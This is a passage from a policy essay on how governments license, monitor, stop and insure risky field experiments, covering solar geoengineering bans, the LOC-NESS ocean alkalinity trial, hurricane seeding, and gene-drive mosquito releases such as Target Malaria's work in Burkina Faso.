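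Three American states have banned solar geoengineering: Tennessee in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Florida also repealed its rules for licensing weather modification and made violating the ban a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. A ban is simple and prevents harmful tests in the state, but it also prevents useful ones. Officials have no discretion to allow the release of a kilogram of salt while forbidding the release of a tonne of sulphur.

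The University of Houston Law Center's 2026 proposal for state permits would restore a state's discretion to refuse a badly designed test and attach conditions to a good one. The idea is not new, since Texas already licenses cloud seeding.

A state can ban or permit experiments only within its own borders. A sponsor barred from Florida can try one of the 47 states without a ban, and particles released in the stratosphere would soon drift over states that had no part in the decision. A national minimum standard would address both problems within the United States, but President Carter's 1977 directive binds only federal agencies, so it does not provide one.

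### The biodiversity convention

Nearly every country belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, though the United States does not. In 2010 its parties adopted the broadest international statement on geoengineering. They invited governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and governments have properly considered the risks. The invitation applies as long as there is no effective global regulation, and there is still none.

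The parties made an exception for small scientific studies. These must take place in a "controlled setting", meet a need for specific data and go through a thorough assessment beforehand. They must also comply with the treaty's principle that a state should not damage the environment beyond its borders.

The 2010 decision only invites governments to act, so it does not bind them, although campaigners often call it a moratorium. It is also unclear which research the decision allows. A strict reader would take "controlled setting" to mean a laboratory or a closed tank, which would exclude all field experiments. ARIA could reply that a brief spray of seawater surrounded by instruments is controlled too. The parties gave nobody the authority to settle the question, so each government decides for itself whether an experiment on its territory qualifies.

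The parties repeated their position in 2012 and 2016, adding in 2016 that more research was needed to understand the effects. After the parties met in Colombia in 2024, Climate Action Network's *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed* criticized their new decision on climate change for lacking strong language on the threat from geoengineering. The parties met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 and adopted nearly 50 decisions. allAfrica's *COP17* lists marine biodiversity and synthetic biology among the subjects but does not mention geoengineering. No change to the 2010 position is known.

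### Local approval or a global mandate

The dispute over the Arctic ice experiment was about whose consent was enough. ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval in December, but wanted ARIA to make its best effort to obtain consent from two larger organisations: the Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit in several countries, and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represents Inuit in Canada. If they had not consented by the planned start, ARIA could consider postponing the experiment.

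The committee accepted that the tests were small but based its argument on the sponsors' stated ambitions. Real Ice, one of the companies involved, says its mission is to "prove and scale" ways of preserving Arctic ice, and the Cambridge centre that leads the project hopes to use its methods at scale within five to ten years. Ice thickening on that scale could affect Inuit far from the two test sites. The committee also expected the experiment to set a precedent for the rest of ARIA's programme.

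Nine days later ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the funding. In his reply (ARIA, 2025), he treated the consent of Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq as sufficient. He told his staff to do their utmost to consult the two larger organisations before the experiments began, but described their consent as something to build over time. Work was due to start in mid-January, so the organisations had about four weeks, including Christmas, to respond. ARIA (2026) requires the researchers to maintain the consent of the local communities, which can presumably still withdraw it.

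Gur's position is easy to defend if approval is only about physical effects. The pumps make noise near two communities, and those communities know the seals and the ice. A person in Greenland or Brazil will notice nothing. Parson and Keith would similarly leave small tests to national rules. Requiring worldwide agreement would give every country a veto, with the results shown in the table above. Requiring permission from a global body would in practice ban experiments, since no such body can give it.

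Others want a global mandate because they see a trial as a step towards a technology that would affect everyone. They argue that a village cannot consent on behalf of the world, and that a sponsor who needs only one willing community will eventually find one. In 2021 the Saami Council opposed the SCoPEx test flight in Sweden partly on these grounds, and said such research should not advance without full global consensus. The release off Haida Gwaii is also a difficult case for relying on local approval, because the village had voted for it.

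More than 500 academics have signed an open letter, first published in 2022, asking governments to ban outdoor solar geoengineering experiments as well as deployment. They doubt that the world could ever govern the technology fairly, and they see the lack of a global authority as a reason not to start.

Switzerland proposed resolutions on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024, and withdrew both for lack of agreement. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. None of the three groups agreed on a framework for governing the injection of particles into the stratosphere. Players representing states used the unclear distinction between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and often ignored the scientists. Role-playing is weak evidence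 about real diplomacy, but the Swiss proposals also ended without agreement.

The simulations also suggest a problem with relying on local approval alone. Countries that could not check the evidence themselves could not take part on equal terms. Their people have reason to distrust an assurance that a test abroad is harmless, and informal meetings among experts will not reassure them. *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, November 2026) reported on a private gathering of researchers, advocates and funders.

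Residents can reasonably decide whether a small, reversible test takes place near them, but their consent does not authorise a programme that leads to larger ones. Governments could therefore agree by a large majority on a limit on the size of tests, and let national and local authorities decide on individual experiments below it. This would avoid a new international negotiation over each experiment. It would not satisfy people who object to any outdoor research, and states outside the agreement could ignore the limit.

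Such a ceiling may soon matter, because ARIA is paying £445,000 for a Cornell-led study of the smallest release in the stratosphere that would substantially reduce uncertainty about how cooling particles behave there. POST describes releases of up to 1,000 tonnes as "intermediate", and 1,000 tonnes is a thousand times the limit the National Academies proposed for one experiment. ARIA's own 24-hour rule would probably stop it from funding a test of that size, because the particles would stay up for months. They would also spread over many countries, so no local community could consent for everyone beneath them.

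## Permit conditions, monitoring, stopping and liability

On 13 August 2025 a supply ship spent six hours pumping sodium hydroxide, a strong alkali, into the Gulf of Maine off New England. The release was part of LOC-NESS, an experiment sponsored by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), a non-profit research institute in Massachusetts. LOC-NESS tested whether adding alkali to seawater makes it absorb more carbon dioxide from the air, and whether scientists can measure the extra uptake. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued a permit for the release, and an EPA employee was on board to check that the crew followed it.

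### From application to permit

The United States regulates dumping at sea under the Marine Protection, Research, and Sanctuaries Act of 1972. According to EPA's *Notice of Permit Applications and Tentative Determinations* (2024), the agency may license research for up to 18 months if its scientific merit outweighs the potential damage. The Act covers companies as well as public institutes, and in March 2026 EPA issued another research permit under it to the company Carboniferous.

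WHOI originally applied to make two releases of a 50 per cent solution, the second up to ten times as large as the first. It eventually made only one:

| | First release, as planned | Second release, as planned | Actual release, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | South of Martha's Vineyard, 15 km from the nearest shore | Wilkinson Basin, 61 km from the nearest shore | Wilkinson Basin |
| Volume | Up to 6,600 gallons (25,000 litres) | Up to 66,000 gallons (250,000 litres) | 16,500 gallons (62,000 litres) |
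| Duration | 90 minutes | A few hours | Six hours |
| Monitoring | Up to 5 days | Up to 14 days | Four more days by ship, then a week by underwater gliders |

In May 2024, EPA proposed to approve both releases, and it received more than 250 comments over two comment periods totaling 75 days. Many fishermen had never heard of the idea. In National Fisherman's *Fishermen voice concerns about ocean alkalinity experiments*, Jerry Leeman, who heads a New England fishermen's association, recalled that about forty people at a fisheries meeting that June were shocked to learn of it. The Maine Department of Marine Resources (2024) also raised concerns, while the conservation group Ocean Visions (2024) supported the permits.

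WHOI withdrew its application for the first release late in 2024, after more laboratory work and meetings with fishing groups, according to EPA's *LOC-NESS Wilkinson Basin Study Research Permit*. It also cut the second release by 75 per cent and redesigned the pumping so that the alkali would mix faster.

These changes made the experiment smaller but removed a safeguard. Under the original plan, EPA could have altered or revoked the second permit if the first release had gone badly. WHOI instead rehearsed in a 10-million-litre open-air tank at a Navy facility, and its first ocean release was two and a half times the volume originally planned for that step.

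NOAA's fisheries service, which EPA had to consult, recommended laboratory tests on the eggs and larvae of cod, herring and other fish before anyone used the method commercially. EPA (2025) agreed that the tests would be valuable, but said it was assessing one small study and had no basis for assessing a hypothetical industry. WHOI had arranged federal funding for tests on lobster and herring, but the government later withdrew it. The team now plans to test the larvae of lobster in 2026 and of tautog, a fish, in 2027.

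EPA issued the permit in April 2025, after finding that the release would not unreasonably endanger human health or the marine environment. The permit allows a release of up to about 17,000 gallons, according to WHOI's *LOC-NESS Project Receives EPA Permit* (2025). The process took more than two and a half years.

### The release and its results

The crew mixed red dye into the alkali so that scientists could track it. A research ship followed 200 metres behind, measuring the dye and the water's pH, which rises as water becomes more alkaline. The ship sent the readings live to the engineer controlling the pumps.

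In *Novel experiment turns ocean red* (2025), Sarah Schumann, a commercial fisherman who was on board as an observer for her industry, describes the conditions the crew worked under. Two wildlife observers would halt the release if a North Atlantic right whale came within 500 yards. The crew had to finish within 12 hours and take corrective action if the pH rose above 8.7.

No whales appeared, but the pH slightly exceeded 8.7 three or four hours into the release (Schumann's two published accounts differ on the time). The engineer consulted the research ship and halved the flow. *LOC-NESS Project Update* (Rheuban and McCorkle, 2026), a presentation by two of the project's scientists, reported that the pH stayed within permitted limits. This is consistent with Schumann's accounts if 8.7 was the level at which the crew had to react rather than the maximum allowed. EPA's draft conditions had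 required the crew to keep the pH from staying above 9 for more than an hour.

The treated patch grew to about 800 metres across, matching the half a square kilometre that EPA had expected. Its pH was 8.3 when monitoring began, compared with 7.95 before the release, and took about four days to return to 7.95. WHOI's *Preliminary results from the first EPA-permitted ocean alkalinity enhancement (OAE) field trial* (2026) describes this as within the expected time. However, in its letter to the fisheries service, EPA had forecast that the pH would be "near baseline conditions within 24 hours". "Near" is imprecise, but full recovery took longer than most readers of that letter would have expected.

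Rheuban and McCorkle estimated that the patch absorbed about three tonnes of carbon dioxide in four days (range two to ten), out of a possible 50 tonnes. Uptake continued after the ship left, so most of the carbon the method is supposed to store has to be calculated rather than observed. This matters more for companies selling carbon credits than for WHOI, which does not sell them.

The team found no significant differences in bacteria, plankton, or fish and lobster larvae between the inside and outside of the patch. WHOI summarised this as "no measurable impact to ocean life", which is somewhat too broad because the scientists did not measure effects on larger animals and still consider the effects on fisheries uncertain. A few net tows through a small patch would also probably miss anything but a large fall in larval numbers. The results are preliminary, and the permit required a final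 report a year after the trial.

### What makes a stop rule useful

The pH rule worked because readings arrived while the pumps were running, an engineer could act on them at once, and the alkali diluted quickly. The EPA expected the pH in the ship's wake to fall below 9 within 12 seconds. Halving the flow therefore reduced the strongest exposure almost immediately, even though the whole patch took days to disappear.

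The team could not have used counts of dead larvae for the same purpose, because it needed months to analyse its samples. Laboratory experiments supported using pH as a proxy for biological harm. In tests on *Calanus finmarchicus*, a tiny crustacean that right whales eat, ten minutes at pH 10.5 had an effect, but one or five minutes did not, and neither did exposure to pH 9. The trigger of 8.7 was below any level known to harm this species, so the crew had time to react. The trigger was less informative about harm to fish eggs and larvae. EPA had reviewed several recent studies of how young fish respond to short exposures, but agreed with the fisheries service that more tests could be useful.

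The arrangement was weaker on who had the authority to stop the experiment. The person who cut the flow worked for the sponsor, and a sponsor that has spent years preparing for one day at sea has good reason to continue. He followed the rule, with a federal official and a fisherman on board. If the sponsor were a company with credits to sell, it would be safer to let an independent observer order the stop.

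Some effects continue even if the sponsor stops the experiment quickly. If particles stay in the stratosphere for an average of one year and their number declines exponentially, about 37 per cent would remain a year after the last release. Stopping would help even less with an organism that breeds or a program that has already copied itself elsewhere. A single explosion, such as Starfish Prime, cannot be stopped after detonation.

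Stopping can also do harm. If a large solar geoengineering programme had been offsetting decades of warming, ending it suddenly would let much of that warming return within a decade or two. Small trials do not carry this risk, so a stopping rule that is safe for a trial may be dangerous for a deployment.

### Seeding hurricanes

Nobody can stop a hurricane after an experiment has altered it, so the American researchers who tried to weaken hurricanes in the 1960s relied on choosing suitable storms.

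In October 1947, Project Cirrus, a weather research programme run by General Electric and the US military, dropped about 80 kilograms of dry ice into a hurricane moving out to sea off Florida. The storm then turned west and struck the coast near Savannah, Georgia. Irving Langmuir, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist who led the science, believed the seeding had changed its course. Georgians blamed the experimenters and threatened to sue.

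Meteorologists later found that the storm had begun to turn before the aircraft reached it, and that a hurricane in 1906 had followed a similar path without seeding. So the turn was probably natural. But the crew had no reliable forecast of where the storm would have gone on its own, so neither Langmuir nor his critics could settle at the time whether seeding had caused the turn.

A simple formula shows what they lacked. Suppose that a fraction *q* of similar storms turn towards land without seeding and a larger fraction *r* turn after seeding. If seeding never prevents a turn, the chance that it caused a particular one is

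(*r* − *q*) / *r*.

If 10 per cent of storms turn without seeding and 15 per cent turn with it, the chance that seeding caused a given seeded storm to turn is one in three. A court that asks whether seeding was more likely than not the cause would need seeding to have more than doubled the chance of a turn. If the storm was already turning when it was seeded, it would almost certainly have turned anyway, so the chance that seeding was responsible is small. Without an estimate of how likely the storm was to turn unseeded, a turn after seeding is very weak evidence that seeding caused it.

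Project Stormfury, which the Navy and the Weather Bureau began in 1962, seeded a hurricane only if forecasters gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of coming near inhabited land within a day. The rule was sensible for a single flight but gave fairly weak protection over a long programme. If eight flights on separate days each carried a risk of just under 10 per cent, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one storm approaching land would be about 57 per cent.

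The rule did not prevent false accusations either. In 1965 the researchers planned to seed Hurricane Betsy but cancelled when the storm turned towards land. Newspapers had already reported that the seeding was going ahead, and the project's staff spent about two months convincing Congress that they had not seeded it. A public log of each flight, including cancelled ones, would have let the staff refute the accusation much sooner.

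The safety rule also left few storms to study. Stormfury's best result came in 1969, when Hurricane Debbie's strongest winds fell by about 30 per cent after one day of seeding and 15 per cent after another. The researchers had predicted a fall because they believed that silver iodide would freeze very cold water in the clouds, creating a new, wider ring of storms around the eye and slowing the wind. But later flights showed that unseeded hurricanes often form such rings and weaken, and that hurricanes contain too little of this cold water for seeding to have much effect. The project ended in 1983.

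Debbie shows that a correct forecast of what happens after treatment does not prove that the treatment caused it, because the same thing may happen without treatment. LOC-NESS could compare treated water with untreated water nearby. An experiment that affected the whole atmosphere would leave no untreated air for comparison, so its sponsor would have to publish a forecast of the climate without treatment beforehand and accept a large margin of error.

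### Who pays

Compensation is easiest to claim when the cause is obvious and the victim does not have to prove negligence. The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a launching state absolutely liable, without proof of negligence, for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. Launching states include the country that launches the object or orders the launch and the country whose territory or facility is used, so governments are also liable for launches by private companies. For damage in space, the victim has to prove fault, and so would the owner of a satellite damaged by another high-altitude nuclear test like Starfish Prime.

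On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a thinly populated area. Canada and the United States searched for the debris for months. The work cost Canada almost 14 million Canadian dollars, of which it claimed about six million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million without admitting liability.

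Canada had an unusually strong case, since the debris was unmistakable and the convention did not require proof of negligence, yet it recovered only about a fifth of its costs. One difficulty was that the convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, which does not clearly include the cost of searching empty land. Canada also could not easily force payment. If talks fail, either side can request a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be.

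Harm from most other experiments comes under weaker rules. A state is generally responsible for transboundary harm only if it broke a duty, usually by failing to take proper care. A government that had carefully assessed, licensed and monitored a trial might owe nothing for an honest mistake. The same particles could lead to different claims depending on the vehicle that released them, because the convention covers space objects but not balloons.

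In 2006 the International Law Commission proposed that states make operators liable for harm without proof of fault, require them to hold insurance or other financial security, and make more money available if this is not enough. These principles would help victims considerably, but they do not bind governments, so payments often depend on diplomacy. After fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, the United States paid Japan two million dollars but stated that it did not accept legal liability.

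Courts have also valued environmental damage cautiously. In 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000, mainly for damage to a wetland and related expenses. Costa Rica had claimed $6.7 million. Damage on the high seas may have no claimant. The reactor core of another Soviet satellite, Cosmos 1402, fell into the South Atlantic in 1983, and no country is known to have claimed compensation.

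### Insurance and bonds

The United States would have to pay for damage on the ground from a private American launch, so it requires launch companies to buy insurance. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the amount by calculating the largest loss to third parties that is reasonably likely, ignoring losses with a probability below one in ten million. The required coverage cannot exceed $500 million. Under a 1988 law, the government may pay part of any claims that exceed the insurance.

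Compulsory insurance reduces the judgment-proof problem, in which a sponsor could cause more harm than it could pay for. It also gives the insurer a reason to inspect the experiment and charge more for a dangerous design. It suits a trial like LOC-NESS because insurers have long experience with the plausible accidents, which include chemical spills, collisions and injuries to the crew.

A bond is money that the sponsor deposits beforehand and gets back if nothing goes wrong. Because the money is already set aside, victims do not have to find the sponsor or wait for it to sell assets, but somebody still has to decide whether the experiment caused the harm. A regulator can avoid some disputes over causation by tying loss of the bond to a measurement. For example, a sponsor might lose a fixed sum if the water's pH stayed above 9 for more than an hour, whether or not anyone could show that fish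 had died. The regulator also has to hold the bond long enough for delayed harm to appear, which could make a small university trial unaffordable.

Neither method works for a loss larger than the insurer's own funds. A one in a million chance of destroying $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of the world's economic output, has an expected loss of $100 million. But an insurer with $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10,000. It could profitably sell a policy for a small fraction of that $100 million, and the sponsor would hold a certificate that would be worthless if the disaster happened. Spreading the policy among several insurers raises the limit, but a global disaster would produce claims against all of them at once.

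Insurers would also struggle to price the risk, because they usually set premiums from past losses and there is no record of planetary accidents. A government could charge the sponsor a fee equal to the expected loss, which would discourage reckless experiments even though nobody could compensate the victims. However, it would need an agreed probability of an accident, and the collider reviews produced upper limits on that probability that differed by orders of magnitude for the same machine. For losses this large, the licensing authority has to limit or refuse the experiment beforehand.

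## Experiments with organisms that spread on their own

To make an experiment safer, licensing authorities often begin by limiting how much the sponsor may release, but this may not contain an organism that spreads on its own. In August 2025 researchers in Burkina Faso released about 16,000 genetically modified mosquitoes, weighing perhaps 20 or 30 grams in total. The one-tonne limit that the National Academies proposed for a solar geoengineering test would allow more than 30,000 releases of that size. The modification in these mosquitoes would have died out by itself, but a few grams of mosquitoes carrying a gene drive could, in theory, alter the species across much of Africa.

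### How a gene drive spreads

Insects, like people, have two copies of most genes and pass one at random to each offspring, so a modification in only one copy reaches half the offspring. A homing gene drive includes instructions for a molecular cutting tool, usually CRISPR. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, the tool cuts the chromosome that lacks the drive at the matching place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive.

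Let *p* be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of the gene in the population. The conversion rate *c* is the fraction of ordinary copies that the drive replaces in insects with one copy of each kind. If the insects mate at random, *p*² of them have two copies of the drive and pass it to all their offspring. Another 2*p*(1 − *p*) have one copy. Half their offspring would inherit the drive anyway, and conversion adds a fraction *c* of the other half, which makes (1 + *c*)/2 in total. The frequency in the next generation is therefore

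*p*′ = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + *c*)/2 = *p* + *c* *p*(1 − *p*).

An ordinary gene has *c* = 0 and stays at the same frequency. With *c* = 0.9, a drive that starts at 1 per cent passes one half in seven generations:

| Generation | Frequency, starting at 1% | Frequency, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 22% | 2% |
| 7 | 58% | 9% |
| 9 | 95% | 27% |
| 11 | Over 99% | 68% |

Cutting the release of a gene drive by 90 per cent delays the halfway point of its spread by only four generations, or about three months for a malaria mosquito. The same cut in a release of mineral dust would remove about 90 per cent of its effect. A limit on quantity therefore slightly delays a gene drive but hardly changes the result.

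The formula assumes a large, well-mixed population and a drive that does its carriers no harm. In reality, a very small release might die out by chance, and distance between villages would slow the spread. Suppose also that insects with one copy of the drive leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring than wild ones. While the drive is rare, its frequency is multiplied each generation by

(1 + *c*)(1 − *s*).

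With *c* = 0.9, this is greater than one as long as *s* is below about 47 per cent. A drive can therefore spread even if it nearly halves the number of offspring its carriers have, whereas an ordinary modification that reduces that number even slightly becomes rarer. Krystal Birungi, who works for the research consortium Target Malaria in Uganda, says in Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* that a modification usually disappears quickly if it does not benefit the mosquitoes, so researchers would have to release large numbers of them without a drive.

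Target Malaria's most advanced drives disrupt a gene called *doublesex*. Females with two copies of the drive are sterile, but males and most females with one copy can still breed. Most of the harm to the population therefore comes after the drive has become common. In December 2025 the researchers published results for a version that also produces mostly males, according to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*. This version eliminated caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main carriers of malaria in Africa, and no resistance appeared.

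Resistance arises when a cell repairs the cut without copying the drive and changes the sequence that the tool recognises. If the altered gene still works, insects that carry it have an advantage over those with the drive, and the drive may spread at first and then disappear. The researchers chose *doublesex* because most changes to the target sequence break the gene and so give the insect no advantage.

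Caged populations are too small to rule out rare forms of resistance. Suppose, for illustration, that one cut in a million leaves a working gene that the drive can no longer recognise. An experiment with 6,000 cuts would have a 0.6 per cent chance of producing such a gene, but a wild population with ten million cuts would produce about ten. The cage results are good evidence that the drive works, but much weaker evidence that it would keep working in the field.

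### Designs that limit themselves

Researchers can also build organisms that stop spreading by themselves. Sterile males leave no young, so their modification disappears within a generation. In a daisy-chain drive, which Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed, each genetic element in a chain drives the next, but nothing drives the first. The first element gradually disappears from the population, and the others then stop spreading in turn.

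Threshold-dependent drives spread only if they are already common. In one design, matings between modified and wild insects produce few healthy young, so the rarer type does worse because it mostly meets the other type. If the two are otherwise equally fit, the modification spreads when its frequency is above 50 per cent and disappears below that. A few insects that strayed into a neighbouring country would therefore probably have no lasting effect, and the sponsor could reverse the experiment by releasing enough wild insects.

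Limits on quantity work again for these designs, because the sponsor has to release roughly as many insects as already live in the area. That requirement also makes the designs expensive to use against malaria. A self-sustaining drive is attractive because it would reach remote villages where health workers cannot keep releasing mosquitoes. *Gene drive and mosquitoes* (Birungi, 2025) cites a model covering 13 West African countries, in which drives reduced the mosquitoes that carry malaria by 71 to 98 per cent. Much of that benefit depends on the drive spreading far from the release site.

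### The Cartagena Protocol and borders

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity that has been in force since 2003, governs the movement of living modified organisms between countries. It sets out a procedure for the first shipment of an organism that the importer intends to release into the environment:

1. The exporter, or its government, notifies the importing country in writing and describes the organism, its modification and its intended use.
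2. The importing country acknowledges the notice within 90 days.
3. It bases its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for.
4. Within 270 days of the notice, it approves the import, with or without conditions, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline.

The importing country's silence does not count as consent, and the country may refuse even if the science is uncertain. This gives it a veto, which the general duty to notify and consult other countries does not provide.

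The procedure works when someone ships eggs from a European laboratory to an African one for release, because the exporter can send the notice and customs officers can stop the package. When a mosquito flies across a border, there is no exporter or package. Researchers in Mali reported in 2019 that they had caught malaria mosquitoes up to 290 metres above the ground, and estimated that the wind could carry such insects as far as 300 km in a night. Burkina Faso has six neighbours, including Ghana. If Burkina Faso approved a gene drive and Ghana refused it, the drive would probably reach Ghana anyway.

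The Protocol has weaker rules for unintentional border crossings. Governments must take appropriate measures to prevent them, including requiring a risk assessment before a first release. A government must also notify and consult other countries if it learns of a release that may cross a border and is likely to have significant adverse effects on biodiversity. But the releasing government judges whether such effects are likely. If it believes that a gene drive will save lives and harm only one mosquito species, it may conclude that it has no duty to notify other countries.

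It is also odd to call a crossing unintentional if the sponsor's forecast shows the drive spreading through 13 countries. Governments could close the gap by treating any release that they expect to cross a border as an export to each country within the forecast range. Each of those countries could then veto the release, so a regional body that decided by a large majority would be more practical. No such body yet has the power to approve a release for all of West Africa.

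A supplementary treaty on liability, in force since 2018, also covers unintentional border crossings. It requires governments to make the operator respond to damage, for instance by containing it or restoring what was lost, though both may be impossible with a self-sustaining gene drive.

### From cage to open release

The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes recommends testing in stages, with a fresh decision before each:

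1. Laboratory work and small indoor cages.
2. A large cage outdoors or a small release at an isolated site.
3. Larger open releases that measure the effect on mosquitoes and disease.
4. Routine use, with continued monitoring.

According to News Ghana's *Inside the science*, Target Malaria researchers first observe colonies of modified mosquitoes over several generations. They then put the modified mosquitoes with wild ones in small cages, and later in large indoor enclosures that imitate natural conditions. They also compare how long the insects live, how they bite and how well they resist insecticide.

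Testing a chemical or a sterile insect in stages limits the damage if the results of an earlier stage were misleading. Moving from a cage to an isolated site is much riskier with a self-sustaining gene drive, because a few escaped carriers could start the open release without anyone's approval. Using an island in a lake or far out at sea reduces the risk, but insects can still reach the mainland by wind, boat or aircraft. When Australian scientists tested the rabbit virus on Wardang Island in 1995, flying insects probably carried it off the island within months. An island test of a gene drive therefore needs approval from every country that escaped carriers could plausibly reach.

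Target Malaria has tried to lower this risk by changing the organism as well as the site. It planned to release sterile males first, then fertile males without a gene drive, and only then mosquitoes with one. The early releases show how far mosquitoes fly, how long they survive and whether local teams can rear and track them. They also give regulators and villagers practice making decisions. But they don't directly show how fast a drive would spread or whether it would meet resistance.

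### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a non-profit consortium supported by the Gates Foundation, began working in Burkina Faso in 2012. On 1 July 2019 it released genetically modified, sterile male mosquitoes in the village of Bana. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*, an account by the project's field coordinator, describes this as the first release of its kind on the continent.

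The next strain, called male bias, consisted of fertile males whose offspring were almost all male. Only female mosquitoes bite, and fewer females lay fewer eggs. This strain had no gene drive either. Target Malaria reports that the National Biosafety Agency authorised a release on 11 July 2025. Four days later the environmental assessment agency gave a favourable opinion, based on an independent study of the environmental and social effects. A health research ethics committee also approved the release, and the villages concerned agreed to it.

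The researchers released the 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that a week later police raided the research institute in Bobo-Dioulasso that ran the project. They sealed its laboratories and searched staff, saying they might have mosquitoes in their pockets. On 22 August the research ministry announced the end of all the project's activities. The scientists killed their remaining mosquitoes, and a government team sprayed the village with insecticide.

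The ministry gave no reasons in its announcement, according to Patinvoh (2025) in *Burkina*, but later reports give some. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* mentions biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, while Kupferschmidt reports that the government cited a lack of public support, after a disinformation campaign against the project. A coalition of civil society groups had campaigned against the project for years and called the technology unpredictable. Pulse Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project* reports that critics spoke of "scientific neo-colonialism" and that the military government had already revoked the licences of several foreign organisations.

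Politics probably explains the decision better than biosafety does. The biosafety agency, which works under the same research ministry that ended the project, had found the release acceptable six weeks earlier, and no new evidence of harm is known to have appeared in between. Officials judged the mosquitoes safe enough when they granted the permits, but much of the opposition was about who controlled the research and what it would lead to. Village consent did not settle those questions, just as the consent of two Arctic communities did not settle the dispute over ARIA's ice experiment.

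The government could still reverse its decision because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive. The modification would have gradually disappeared among the descendants of any that survived the spraying. If the mosquitoes had carried a self-sustaining drive, a week might have been long enough for some to mate and move beyond the village, and spraying would have been much less effective. A government therefore needs to settle its political doubts before it approves a drive, since it may not be able to act on them afterwards.

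Nakkazi (2025) reports in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* that the closure also disrupted plans in Uganda. In April 2026 Ugandan scientists were still studying the male-bias strain in containment, according to Pulse Uganda's *Ugandan scientists create new sterile mosquito breed to fight malaria*. Mark Benedict, a mosquito geneticist who used to work for Target Malaria, told Kupferschmidt that finding field sites had become much harder. Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes, but UA.News reports that Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common.

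Delay can also do harm, since malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that campaigners describe the dangers of gene drives vividly but not the dangers of doing nothing. This is a strong argument for research, though it does not show that a drive would work or that better bed nets, drugs and vaccines could not save the same lives.

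### Decisions on gene drives and synthetic biology

At the biodiversity convention's 2018 conference in Egypt, campaigners asked for a moratorium on releasing gene drives. The parties refused, but agreed on three conditions that also apply to experimental releases. Governments should consider a release only after a scientifically sound, case-specific risk assessment, and only with measures in place to avoid or reduce harm. Where appropriate, they should also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. Governments decide for themselves when consent is appropriate, and nobody enforces the decision the parties reached.

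At a 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, the parties to the Cartagena Protocol welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of organisms with gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports such research, praised the guidance's case-by-case approach. The Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of genetic engineering, was unhappy with the wider talks on synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things. An expert group had recommended deeper assessments of several new technologies, but some countries that export modified organisms wanted to focus on training and technology transfer instead.

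Accounts of the next round of talks, in Nairobi in the summer of 2026, are hard to reconcile. The CBD Secretariat's *Parties recognise the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026) reported widespread consensus on synthetic biology. The Third World Network wrote that major differences remained and that the draft was full of brackets, which mark wording that governments have not yet agreed on. Governments then adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms in Yerevan that October, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). These decisions are not known to include a moratorium on gene drives, so the three conditions of 2018 probably still apply.

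Conservationists have had a similar argument, because a gene drive might also remove invasive rats from an island or protect a rare species from disease. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and campaign groups, voted on two motions in Abu Dhabi. News Ghana's *IUCN Adopts Science-Based Policy on Synthetic Biology for Conservation* reports that members adopted a policy for judging uses of synthetic biology and rejected a moratorium on genetic interventions in natural ecosystems. One example in the debate before the vote was laboratory work in Hawaii on a gene drive against avian malaria, which threatens native birds.

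Opponents in Grist's *Global conservation body backs genetically modified wildlife over Indigenous opposition* replied that releases would be irreversible and that there was no evidence they could be safe. That is a good reason to refuse an open release today, but a weaker reason to stop contained research, which is how scientists would get the evidence. The IUCN's votes do not bind governments, so a country can still ban releases.

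### Mirror-image bacteria

Staged testing assumes that the first stage is safe. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that this may not be true of mirror-image bacteria, and that nobody should make them. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

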